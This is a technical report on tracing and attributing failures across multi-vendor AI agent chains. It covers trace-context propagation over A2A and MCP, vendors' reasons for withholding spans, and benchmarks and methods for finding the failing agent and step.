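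In 44% of the failed ThinkDepth.ai runs with Qwen, the agent read missing or flat data as a sign of health, and in 52% it never compared the failure with a healthy baseline. With Claude, the most common error was misunderstanding what the telemetry meant, which could lead the agent to confuse the calling service with the called one. This error occurred in 86% of the failed runs, though there were fewer of them than with Qwen.

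Scores are much lower when a system must give a more complete answer. In OpenRCA, it may have to identify the component, the reason and the start time to within a minute, from about 2 gigabytes of data covering half an hour. The benchmark's own agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, got every required element right in 11% to 29% of cases, depending on the dataset (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026, *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*). *DataTrace* (2026) describes even strong models as solving well under half of OpenRCA's cases.

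Knowledge of past failures helped a great deal. Gopal and Krishnan gave a language model failures with known causes from one deployment of an online market and had it write rules for telling faults apart. On a second deployment of the same system, these rules raised their own method's score from 14.1% to 35.9%. When they also removed the fixed five-step procedure the model had followed, the score reached 42.3%, although that further gain could be chance. Writing such rules requires records of solved failures from a very similar system, which a vendor might have for its own agent but a customer would not.

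### Right answers without the right path

An investigator can name the right service for the wrong reason, so *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also scores the path from cause to symptom. Because the researchers know which fault was injected, they can trace its effects forwards from service to service and record that path. Across 500 failures, the 11 language models tested named at least one truly faulty service in 76.0% of cases on average, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5%. About a fifth of the correct answers therefore lacked a verified path. The models named exactly the right set of causes in 20.7% of cases.

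Lu and colleagues found a similar gap with a measure called F1, which for the links in a path is

F1 = 2 × (correct links) / (links reported + links in the true path)

Suppose E slows C and C slows A, so the true path has the links E → C and C → A. An agent that reports E → C and E → A has found all three services and the right cause, but its F1 for links is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. No agent averaged a link F1 above 0.67, even in cases where it named the right service.

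This may not matter to an engineer who only needs to know which service to restart, but it matters more between companies. A customer who told vendor C that its agent was at fault, but could not show how the error reached the booking, would struggle to persuade the vendor.

Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in these studies, so current scores may be higher. On the 500 failures from Train Ticket, however, switching ThinkDepth.ai from Qwen to the stronger Claude improved its answers much more than its explanations. Its Top@1 rose by almost 11 percentage points, while its F1 for links in correctly solved cases rose only from 0.66 to 0.67.

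### Faults in the content of a reply

The faults in these tests most like the wrong month in the travel booking are those that change what a service returns. In Fang and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, some of these faults replace or edit the body of a reply on its way back to the caller, and one, called JVMReturn, changes a function's return value. Fang and colleagues report that accuracy drops sharply for JVMReturn.

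Lu and colleagues' agents seem to do better. ThinkDepth.ai found the faulty service in 87% or 88% of failures involving HTTP, the protocol that carries requests and replies on the web. But that figure doesn't show how accurate the agent is on wrong content, because the group combines altered replies with aborted requests, delays and changed status codes, most of which leave obvious signs in the telemetry.

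How the failures were selected is a bigger problem. Fang and colleagues kept a failure only if it lowered the success rate or made users wait longer. If Train Ticket had quoted the wrong fare at its normal speed and with a success code, neither measure would have changed, and the failure would not be in the benchmark. The benchmark includes altered replies only if they also caused an error or a delay somewhere. Its scores therefore don't apply to a failure like the travel booking, in which every hop reports success.

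### Incidents in production

There is much less evidence from real incidents. Ikram and colleagues' method gave a useful answer for a stuck queue in production, and Li and colleagues' method did the same for a production failure in a banking database, but single cases are not enough to estimate a success rate. OpenRCA's faults were injected too, although Gopal and Krishnan call its data real-world telemetry.

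In *TORAI*, Pham, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested their method on 270 injected failures and then on ten real incidents at a major internet provider. The method ranked the true cause among its top three suspects in all ten real incidents. This is encouraging, but ten incidents are too few to establish a success rate precisely. A method that succeeded 75% of the time would get all ten right in about one of every 18 tests of ten incidents.

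TORAI is designed to work even when some services produce no traces, including closed software that an operator cannot modify. It gives each service separate severity scores for its metrics, logs and traces, groups services with similar scores, and looks for causes within each group. It does not need a call graph, so a service without traces can still be identified as a possible cause if its metrics or logs look abnormal.

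If one kind of data is missing, TORAI sets the score for that kind to zero, as if there were no anomaly. This works while the other kinds are available, and operators can often measure the response times and error rates of closed software from outside. But a vendor's agent that replied promptly, reported success and shared no records would score zero on everything, just like a healthy service.

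## Carrying a trace into another company's agent

A vendor's agent usually produces records even when the vendor doesn't share them. The vendor can trace the agent with the same tools as any other program, and the traceparent header can join that trace to the customer's. How much the customer learns depends on what the vendor does with the header and its own spans.

### Who holds which spans

If all three companies in the travel booking have instrumented their agents, the booking produces 11 spans, not counting the customer's own calls to a language model. The times are made up and in seconds.

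```
Span                                      Time     Held by
Coordinating agent's task                 0–60     Customer
├── Call to travel agent                  2–45     Customer
│   └── Travel agent's task               3–44     Vendor B
│       ├── Model writes fare request     4–8      Vendor B
│       ├── Call to fare agent            8–20     Vendor B
│       │   └── Fare agent's task         9–19     Vendor C
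│       │       ├── Model chooses search  9–12     Vendor C
│       │       └── Fare search           12–18    Vendor C
│       └── Model builds itinerary        20–44    Vendor B
├── Checking agent's task                 46–55    Customer
└── Booking                               56–60    Customer
```

The customer might see all of this or very little of it:

| Hop | Spans | If vendors share their spans | If vendors only pass the identifier on | If vendors start new traces |
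|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | 3 | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Vendor B's travel agent | 4 | Visible | Hidden, with the customer's trace id | Hidden, with another trace id |
| Vendor C's fare agent | 3 | Visible | Hidden, with the customer's trace id | Hidden, with another trace id |
| Checking agent | 1 | Visible | Visible | Visible |

If the vendors share their spans, the customer can see that vendor B's agent worked for 41 seconds and spent 12 of them waiting for vendor C. If the spans include the messages, the customer can also read which month vendor B asked for.

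If the vendors only pass on the trace id, the customer has a single span for the call to vendor B, with a duration of 43 seconds and a success code. The other seven spans are in the vendors' databases under the same id. The customer can quote that id in a complaint, and engineers at both vendors can search for it.

If the vendors start new traces, the customer sees the same single span, so it cannot tell from its own records whether a vendor kept its trace id or replaced it. However, a search for the customer's trace id at vendor B finds nothing. Vendor B's engineers need another key, such as a link they recorded from the new trace to the old one, or the A2A task identifier. The task identifier works only for the first handover, because vendor B's request to vendor C is a separate task with its own identifier.

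Vendors can also share only some of their spans. Even if vendor C shared nothing, vendor B could show whether the mistake happened at step 2 or step 3 by sharing its span for the call to the fare agent, including the request and the reply. But the customer would then be relying on vendor B's account of a failure that vendor B might have caused.

### What A2A asks of vendors

The A2A specification lists "opaque execution" among its guiding principles, meaning that agents need not reveal how they work. The project's home page gives a commercial reason for this, "preserving intellectual property".

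The specification leaves tracing to established company practice. A separate A2A guide for business users recommends that clients and servers take part in distributed tracing and pass the trace context in standard HTTP headers such as traceparent. The guide uses "should" for both, which marks a recommendation in standards documents, so a vendor can ignore traceparent and still comply. Encrypted connections are a "must", which marks a requirement. The guide also recommends detailed logs that include the task identifier and the trace context, along with an audit trail of what the agent did. It neither requires nor recommends that vendors show any of this to the caller.

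A2A does let the caller retrieve the task, including its state, its outputs and sometimes a history of messages. That history covers only messages between the caller and the agent, so it leaves out vendor B's exchange with vendor C. The customer cannot get that exchange from vendor C either, because an A2A server must restrict each client to the tasks it is authorised to see, and vendor B was the client for the fare task.

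Developers who want more than A2A provides have to add it. According to the documentation for trpc-agent-go, a framework for building agents, tool calls and reasoning steps are outside A2A's scope, but some users want to see them for debugging or auditing. The framework sends them in optional parts of A2A messages.

A2A also allows extensions, which an agent announces in its public description. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes a traceability extension in which an agent returns a list of the steps it took. Each step is a call to a tool or to another agent. If the called agent also supports the extension, its steps can be nested in the caller's list. Vendor B's reply would then contain the call to the fare agent and, under that call, vendor C's fare search.

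Dapper's engineers decided against returning trace data in replies, partly because thousands of spans would have been much larger than a small reply. That objection is weaker for an agent that takes a dozen steps. Google also had a central database to which every service could send its spans, whereas the companies in an agent chain usually have none. If each agent returns its steps in its reply, the companies don't need a central database, and each vendor can decide what to include.

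An A2A extension called "traceability" does not necessarily provide any of this. Aion documents one in which the caller sends its trace context to the server, but the server should not return trace state in its reply, because the design relies on shared logging or tracing systems. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise support for a traceability extension that gives an outside customer no trace data to read.

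### How AG2 connects the two sides

*Tracing Remote Agents* explains how AG2, an open-source framework for building agents, carries a trace over A2A. On the calling side, AG2 wraps the component that sends HTTP requests, so that every request to a remote agent includes a traceparent header with the current span's id. On the receiving side, middleware reads the header before the agent runs and makes the caller's span the active context, so every span the remote agent then creates goes below it in the tree.

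This requires work by both companies. If vendor B has not added the receiving code, its agent ignores the header. The spans also have to end up in the same place. In AG2's example, both programs send their spans to one Collector, so the developer sees a single tree. If they use different databases, AG2 suggests searching each one by hand for the shared trace id. A customer has no access to a vendor's database, so the vendor would have to search that one.

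### How MCP carries the context

The agents in a chain may also use tools that other companies run, usually through MCP. In MCP, the trace context travels inside the message and not in an HTTP header. One HTTP connection can stay open for several tool calls, and a header on the connection would give them all the same parent. Each MCP request can have a field called `_meta` for additional information, and a tool call might include

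```
"_meta": {
  "traceparent": "00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
}
```

The Model Context Protocol project has reserved the names traceparent, tracestate and baggage for this purpose. Baggage is a W3C format for sending other labelled values along with a request. Several libraries already used these names, and the project documented them so that nobody would choose different ones. If one library wrote "io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent" and another looked for "traceparent", the trace would break. According to Model Context Protocol's *Support W3C Trace Context Propagation via _meta per SEP-414*, the convention is part of the specification release of 28 July 2026.

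An agreed name does not create any spans. According to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the project's Ruby library passes the three values through unchanged, and developers must connect them to a tracing system themselves. Kludex (2026) wrote a change to the Python library that creates a span on each side of a call and inserts the context automatically, but the library records nothing until a developer sets up OpenTelemetry. Langfuse, which makes a tracing tool for AI applications, notes that MCP clients and servers produce separate traces by default, which it considers useful when different teams run the two sides.

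### Breaks that nobody intended

Traces often break even when everyone involved wants them to work. Queues are one cause, as at the company Dang and colleagues studied. *Distributed Tracing Across Agent Service Boundaries* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes a coordinating agent that puts a job in a queue for another agent. No HTTP request carries the trace header between them, so one task appears as two unrelated traces.

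The remedy is to attach the identifiers to the queued message. Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol* describes a system that runs A2A over a message broker, the software that manages message queues. The system attaches a trace id to each message, next to the content, and keeps the same id when an agent forwards the task.

Programs that forward requests can also lose the header. kagent is an open-source system for running agents on Kubernetes, and its controller receives A2A requests and sends them on to the right agent. The controller kept the message from each request but built a new request without the original HTTP headers. syn-zhu's *fix: propagate trace context end-to-end for agent Services* (2026) reports a test of the effect. A request with a known trace id was sent through the controller, and a search for that id in Langfuse found nothing. The agent had recorded its work under a new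 id, in 64 entries with no connection to the caller. After syn-zhu changed the controller to copy the header across, a second request produced 69 entries, all under the id sent. The project adopted another developer's fix in March 2026.

Context can also disappear inside one program. In *Propagate open telemetry context to agent execution for consolidated tracing*, a developer named vietk reports that A2A's Java library recorded a request's arrival in one trace and the agent's work in another, because it handed the work to a different group of threads without the context. Dapper's engineers had solved this problem by attaching the context to every callback.

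A missing trace is therefore weak evidence that a vendor has refused to cooperate, since the vendor may not know about the break.

### Why a vendor may refuse

Some vendors will break the trace on purpose by restarting it, which W3C permits as a way to protect privacy. A shared trace id lets companies further down the chain connect related requests. Suppose the customer had also asked another vendor for a hotel, and both vendors used vendor C. Vendor C would see the same trace id twice and could infer that one traveller was behind both requests. W3C describes such concerns as "theoretical rather than practical" and asks companies to restart as few traces as they can. For example, a company might restart traces only for authentication requests that pass between it and an outside service.

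Security gives a vendor a stronger reason. The caller chooses the trace id, and W3C warns that an attacker could forge colliding ids and make the monitoring data unusable. If thousands of unrelated requests arrived with the same id, the vendor's tools would combine them into one meaningless trace. W3C suggests rate limits or different treatment for authenticated callers to protect against this and against callers who run up costs by setting the "sampled" flag. A2A servers must authenticate every request anyway, so vendor B could accept ids from its paying customers and ignore everyone else's.

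W3C also describes a hosted service that records every request its caller has marked with that flag. If vendor B did this, it would have a record of the failed booking even if it normally recorded only one request in 1,024. The two companies would still have to agree on how the customer would see the record.

Trade secrets are a further obstacle. Even spans without message content show which tools an agent uses, how often it calls a model and which other companies it depends on. Vendor B may not want customers to learn that its fares come from vendor C, since they could then go to vendor C directly. Spans with content might also include the instructions vendor B wrote for its model, which could be much of what it sells.

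The messages may also contain personal data. OpenObserve, which makes monitoring software, points out that engineers rarely need to read a database's data to fix a slow query, but usually need to read the prompt and the reply to understand a bad answer from a language model. In a travel booking, the prompt could include names and passport numbers. If vendor B's agent draws on past bookings to plan a trip, its prompts could also include other customers' details, which vendor B may have no right to share. Google's engineers left message content out of Dapper for a similar reason, even though they all worked at one company.

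A vendor also has to consider that the records could become evidence against it. In a dispute over the cost, for example, a span could show that vendor B's agent asked for July when the customer had asked for June.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI

If vendors agree to share spans, the customer's tools must be able to interpret them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out common names for the spans and their attributes. A call to an agent produces a span named `invoke_agent`, followed by the agent's name if it is available to the caller. The span's kind should be CLIENT if the agent runs elsewhere, as vendor B's does. It can be INTERNAL if the agent runs in the same process as its caller, as the customer's checking agent might.

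These are some of the attributes for agent spans:

| Attribute | Content | When to record it |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.agent.version` | The agent's version | When available |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The conversation to which the call belongs | When available |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | The model that produced the reply | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | The length of the reply in tokens, the units of text a model works with | Recommended |
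| `error.type` | The kind of error | If the call ended in an error |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | The developer's instructions to the model | Opt-in |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | The conversation so far, as given to the model | Opt-in |

Opt-in attributes are recorded only if someone switches them on. In the travel booking, if both vendors shared every span but kept the default settings, the customer would see the agents, their models, the length of their replies and no errors. The month would appear only in the opt-in messages or in an attribute that a vendor had added itself. The customer could switch on message content for its own spans, but would learn only what it had sent to vendor B and what it had received.

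OpenTelemetry's AI conventions should be treated as unfinished, although sources disagree. Business Tech Navigator reported that OpenTelemetry's working group had released a stable specification, but the official repository for the conventions, which is better evidence than a news report, showed no published releases in June 2026. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that there were still none on 21 August and that the conventions were marked "Development". In June, OpenTelemetry only moved the conventions from its main collection to a separate repository, where they can develop at their own pace.

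This matters in practice because the names are still changing. Greptime (2026) lists changes to the AI conventions in each release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37, for instance, replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry also advises libraries on version 1.36 or earlier not to switch to newer names by default. Two vendors could therefore both follow the conventions but label the same information differently. A customer who searched for the new name would miss spans from the vendor using the older library.

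### What a buyer could ask for

Since neither A2A nor W3C obliges a vendor to share its spans, a customer who wants them has to negotiate. These requests run roughly from the least to the most demanding:

| Request to the vendor | What it would make possible |
|---|---|
| Keep the customer's trace id, or record it next to the new one | The vendor's engineers can find the failed run when the customer reports it |
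| Record every request marked "sampled", and keep the records for an agreed time | The record of a failed booking still exists when someone looks for it |
| Supply a version number that changes with the model or its instructions | The customer knows when to start a new baseline |
| Share the names and times of the agent's steps, without content | The customer can see which agents took part and how long each one took |
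| Disclose the messages exchanged with other agents after a failure | The customer can tell a wrong request from a wrong reply |
| Allow the customer to rerun a recorded request on the same version | The customer can test a suspected cause |

The first three reveal almost nothing about how the agent works, so a vendor has little reason to refuse them. The customer can check the first before signing, using syn-zhu's method of sending a request with a known trace id and asking the vendor to find it. OpenTelemetry already provides an attribute for the version number, but its conventions do not define which changes require a new version, so the contract would need to specify that replacing the model does. The contract should also name the release of the conventions that the vendor will follow.

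Retries also need a tracing rule. If vendor C's first answer looks wrong, vendor B's agent may ask again with different dates, and the customer needs to see both attempts. Kube Agentic Networking, a project that sets tracing conventions for agents on Kubernetes, recommends one trace id for all attempts.

Message content is the hardest thing to ask the vendor for, but the vendor may not have to disclose whole conversations. It could share a few agreed fields, such as the dates, cabin class and currency of each fare request. The customer would then see the month in each request, but not any detail outside those fields.

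Hashes are another possibility. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. Kube Agentic Networking suggests using hashes to refer to prompts without logging them in full. Vendor B could give the customer a hash of each fare request at the time of the booking and keep the text private. If the booking failed, vendor B would disclose the text, and the customer could recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it since. The hash has to cover the whole message, because anyone could work out the month from a hash of that field alone by trying all 12.

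These terms bind only the vendor that signs them. The customer has a contract with vendor B but none with vendor C, and may not know that vendor C exists, so vendor B would have to get the same terms from its own suppliers. If vendor C refused, vendor B could still record the fare request and the reply, but vendor C's fare search would remain hidden. The customer might then be able to show that vendor C's agent returned the wrong month without finding out why.

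## Finding the failing step in a recorded agent run

Even if both vendors shared everything and the customer had a complete record of the failed booking, someone would still have to work out which agent went wrong, and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution and usually use a language model for it. Most of their evidence comes from teams of agents that they run themselves.

### What counts as the failing step

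The two main test sets define the failing step differently. The older one, Who&When, comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and they take the earliest decisive mistake as the answer. Let τ be the recorded run, and let τ(t) be the same run with step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. For a failed run, the failing step is

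t* = min { t : Z(τ(t)) = 0 }

In the travel booking, steps 3, 4 and 5 could each count as the failing step. The trip would have been right if vendor C's agent had returned fares for the right month (step 3), if vendor B's agent had noticed the wrong month (step 4), or if the customer's checking agent had rejected the itinerary (step 5). Step 3 is the earliest, so the failing agent is vendor C's fare agent.

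The newer test set is TraceElephant, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. They look for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable:

t* = min { t : every possible continuation after step t fails }

Taken literally, this formula would seldom pick an early step, because a later agent might always notice the error by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore consider what each agent's job was. In their example, one agent makes up a fact and a verifier fails to catch it two steps later. They attribute the failure to the verifier, because the run could still have recovered until the verifier missed the error. In the travel booking, the checking agent had the verifier's job, so the failing step is step 5 and the failing agent belongs to the customer.

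Both answers are useful, because the wrong fares came from step 3 and the customer could have stopped them at step 5. But in a dispute, the customer would prefer the first definition and vendor C would prefer the second.

Other papers define the failing step differently. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, allow for failures that no single correction would have prevented, and choose the step whose correction would have helped most. In one of their cases, a team of agents had to find a missing character in a short computer program. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete information at step 8, the coordinator passed it on at step 9, and a third agent made up an answer from it at step 12. Wang and colleagues chose step 12 because correcting either of the earlier steps would not have fully solved the problem. In *ASCon* (2026), the task is instead to identify every faulty agent, its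 faulty steps and the kinds of mistake it made.

### Who&When

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. A program called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of the systems, each for one question. The other is Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents. The questions come from two public collections, GAIA and AssistantBench, and typically require web searches and other tools. Logs from the CaptainAgent systems have at most ten steps, while those from Magentic-One have up to 130.

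Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the failures, nearly half an hour per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled those by discussion.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues then tried three ways of putting the question to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads the log one step at a time and stops as soon as it finds a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

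These are the average scores over short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the original question:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best average scores, 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, came from different methods. On short logs without the correct answer, all three methods found the step less often than random choice, which was right 19.1% of the time. On long logs, no method found it in more than 9% of cases, and on the longest logs accuracy was close to zero.

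The methods were more useful for approximate answers. On long logs, the all-at-once method came within five steps of the labelled mistake 43.1% of the time. All three methods also correctly identified the web browser as the Magentic-One agent that caused the most failures. A company with hundreds of failed bookings could therefore learn which agent to improve first, even if it could not trust the diagnosis of any particular booking.

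### What complete records add

Who&When's logs include what each agent wrote, but not everything it received. The software around an agent often shortens or rewrites messages before the model reads them. If vendor B's agent asked for June fares, vendor C's software might drop the date, and a log of outputs would make it look as if vendor C's model had ignored it. Chen and colleagues found that developers working from outputs alone could not reliably attribute at least 21% of Who&When's failures, or about 39 of the 184.

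TraceElephant includes the missing information. It contains the 220 failures from 380 runs of three systems: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-agent. SWE-agent is a single agent that repairs software, so TraceElephant treats its planning, coordinating and tool-using parts as separate components. A relay program between each system and its language model recorded every request and reply. The records also contain the agents' instructions and tools, the system's design and code, and what is needed to run the task again.

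Three experts who build such systems first labelled the failures independently. They had complete records but did not always pick the same step. Chen and colleagues measured the experts' agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. The experts then discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

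The best method that only read the records gave GPT-4o tools to list the outputs of all the steps and open the full input and output of any one. When given the correct answer to the task or the results of the software tests, the model named the right agent in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3%. Without them, it did so in 59.1% and 26.1%. Rerunning part of the task to test the model's guesses raised the share of steps correctly identified from 30.3% to only 33.3%.

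Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the records to see how much each contributed:

| Records available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without the task description, configuration and system design | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without any of these | 54% | 17% |

Step accuracy rose by 13 percentage points from the first row to the last, which means the step was found in about 29 more of the 220 failures. The paper describes this as a 76% improvement, which is the relative gain, (30 − 17)/17. Because agent accuracy rose by only 22% in relative terms, the paper also concludes that finding the step depends more on complete records than finding the agent does. But agent accuracy rose by 12 points, almost as much as step accuracy, and the relative gains differ mainly because step accuracy started so much lower.

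Vendors would want to keep much of the information removed in this test private. The travel customer would have even less information than was available in the last row, which still includes everything the agents wrote. The customer sees output from vendor C's agent only if vendor B's agent passed it on.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One's runs. GPT-4o located 52% of the mistakes in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan or a wrong assumption may cause no visible trouble until much later.

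### Experts who disagree

The low scores may partly reflect the answer key. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents MP-Bench, a test set that allows several right answers. Three experts independently examined 289 failed runs from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent teams and marked every step they thought had led to the failure. They disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who expected the agents to search the web first would blame a different step from one who accepted their starting with code.

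When the researchers asked language models the same question several times, the answers covered many of the steps that different experts had marked. They conclude that earlier studies underestimated the models by accepting only one answer. This is partly convincing, because a model can't match two experts who disagree, so a single-answer score has a ceiling below 100%. But a method that makes several guesses and can match any of several answers will also score higher without being better. The experts also had no instructions about what a correct strategy looked like, so they had more room to disagree than experts applying a strict definition.

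MP-Bench uses the disagreement to rank steps by the share of experts who marked them as wrong, so a developer can start repairs with the steps that everyone marked. In the travel booking, every expert would probably mark step 3, but only those who think a travel agent should check the fares it receives would mark step 4.

### Training on manufactured failures

Expert labels are expensive, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, produced labels automatically in two ways.

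The first starts with a failed run. A language model that knows the correct solution proposes a small correction to each step in turn, starting from the beginning. After each correction, the system runs the rest of the task again. The first step whose correction leads to success is labelled as the mistake.

The second starts with a successful run and borrows fault injection from service testing. A program picks a step, corrupts it and reruns the rest of the task. If the task now fails, the corrupted step is labelled as the mistake. In the travel booking, this would mean changing June to July in vendor C's reply and seeing whether the customer's checking agent noticed. If it didn't, the label would be step 3, although TraceElephant's definition would give step 5.

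The two methods produced more than 2,000 labelled failures from six systems. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used them to train a small model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher reward. Half of the reward was for naming the right agent. The other half depended on the distance between the predicted step t̂ and the labelled step t*:

reward for the step = exp(−(t̂ − t*)² / 2)

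An exact answer earned 1, an answer one step away earned 0.61, and an answer two steps away earned 0.14, so the model could learn from near misses.

On Who&When, when the model wasn't shown the correct answers to the tasks, training raised its step accuracy from 5.6% to 37.3% on short logs and from 3.5% to 20.7% on long ones. Anthropic's much larger Claude Sonnet 4 scored 38.8% and 19.0%. In one example, a group of agents had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula in the first quarter of 2024. A web-browsing agent fetched a file with the wrong date at step 2, but the mistake became apparent only at step 11. The untrained model attributed the failure to a program error at step 6, while the trained model correctly traced it to the file.

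A vendor could train a model this way on its own agents, since it can run them thousands of times and change any step. A customer could do this only for its own part of the chain.

### Imagining a correction

A2P, short for abduct, act, predict, uses a single prompt and needs neither training nor reruns. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Abduct, Act, Predict*, have a language model read the whole numbered log and reason in three stages. For the travel booking, the stages might go like this:

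1. The model suggests a hidden reason for a suspicious action. Perhaps vendor C's agent read "06/07" as 6 July when vendor B's agent meant 7 June.
2. It proposes the smallest correction, which is to return fares for June.
3. It imagines the next three to five turns. Vendor B's agent builds a June itinerary, the checking agent approves it, and the booking is right.

The model then outputs the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. These stages come from the theory of causal models. Counterfactual attribution for a slow request follows the same pattern, but it uses rules fitted to many measurements, while A2P relies only on the language model's estimate of how the other agents would have behaved.

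Weng and colleagues report that A2P, running on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, reached a step accuracy of 47.5% on Who&When's short logs and 29.3% on its long ones. Without A2P's three stages, the same model scored 16.7% and 12.1%. When Wang and colleagues ran A2P on six other models, it averaged 21.0% on short logs and 8.3% on long ones, with best results of 32.5% and 13.8%. The choice of model may explain some of the gap. Weng and colleagues advise caution because an AI system did about 95% of the work on their paper, including the experiments.

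### Following an error through a graph

Wang and colleagues' own method, DCFA, adds a dependency graph, in which an arrow from one step to another means that the first influenced the second. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the log and lists every step that looks wrong, with a reason.
2. It draws arrows between steps. An arrow from step p to step q has to pass three tests: p came first, q would not have happened without p, and p was enough to bring about q.
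3. Using the graph and the full log, it makes a first guess at the decisive mistake.
4. It writes a corrected version of the log. For each step i that it wants to test, it joins the corrected steps up to i to the original steps after i, and predicts the outcome.
5. Starting from the first guess, it follows the arrows forwards and backwards to the steps whose correction improves the outcome most.
6. It chooses the decisive mistake from this shortlist.

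To measure the improvement, DCFA compares each predicted outcome with the correct one. If S(i) is the similarity between them after correcting the first i steps, the gain from step i is

ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1)

This measure may favour steps that come after the original mistake. If DCFA corrected the travel booking only up to step 3, step 4 would still contain the old itinerary. The predicted outcome might not improve much until DCFA also corrected step 4, which would then get most of the credit.

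Across six language models, DCFA's step accuracy averaged 44.8% on short logs and 20.7% on long ones, compared with 32.3% and 16.7% for the next-best method tested. The search in steps 4 to 6 added less than three percentage points overall, while the time per failure rose from about 32 seconds to 300.

Work on services also uses graphs and counterfactuals, but bases them on different evidence. CIRCA takes its graph's arrows from known calls and fits its predictions to normal data, whereas DCFA uses a language model to judge whether one step caused another. Wang and colleagues fairly describe their graph as "causal-inspired".

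The change helps with agents because a language model needs no baseline from earlier runs. It can judge from general knowledge that a July fare does not answer a request for June. An unannounced model update therefore matters much less than it does for methods that compare a failure with normal operation. But the language model needs the text of the request and the reply to make this judgment.

Other methods also borrow from root-cause analysis for microservices. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) applies causal discovery and Shapley values to agents' logs. *AgentTrace* builds a causal graph from the logs and works backwards from the visible error, without using a language model during diagnosis.

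Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also trace errors backwards, but search separately for loops in which agents repeat an action without making progress. Their method, EMFA, then uses a language model to judge which of up to four suspected steps would have saved the task if corrected. With GPT-4o, EMFA found the right step in 50.0% of short logs and 32.8% of long ones. Without the search for loops, accuracy on short logs fell to 33.3%.

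The layout of the log can matter as much as the method. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) modelled their approach on the trace viewers that engineers use, including one built on OpenTelemetry. Their first step was to group consecutive steps by the same agent. This added no information but raised Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy on short logs from 20.6% to 48.4%. The newer Claude Opus 5 rose only from 46.4% to 48.8%, probably because it could already infer the structure without the grouping.

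The full method uses two AI agents. The first builds a graph of how work passed between steps. The second explores the graph from a suspicious step and moves the blame to an earlier step only if the original log confirms that the error came from there. TraceRCA follows a similar rule for services.

### Scores with newer models

Newer language models do much better than GPT-4o did in 2025, even without a special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, put the question directly to several of them. The table sets some of their results beside the methods above, all on Who&When:

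| Method | Language model | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once (2025) | GPT-4o | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| AgenTracer | Trained Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| A2P | gpt-oss-120b | 47.5% | 29.3% |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| DCFA | DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 53.2% | 22.4% |
| Adaptive Influence Graph | Opus 5 | 55.2% | 29.3% |
| Direct question | Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
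| Direct question | Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| Direct question | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |

Opus 5 also named the right agent in 66.7% of the short logs and 82.1% of the long ones when asked directly.

Small differences in this table mean little. DCFA used the correct answers to the original questions, which several of the other methods did not have. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test on 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on long logs is a single log. When Bakish and colleagues gave Opus 5 the whole log at once, it found the right step in 22.4% of long logs, compared with 35.7% in Zheng and colleagues' test. The choice of logs and the wording of the prompt could both have contributed to this difference.

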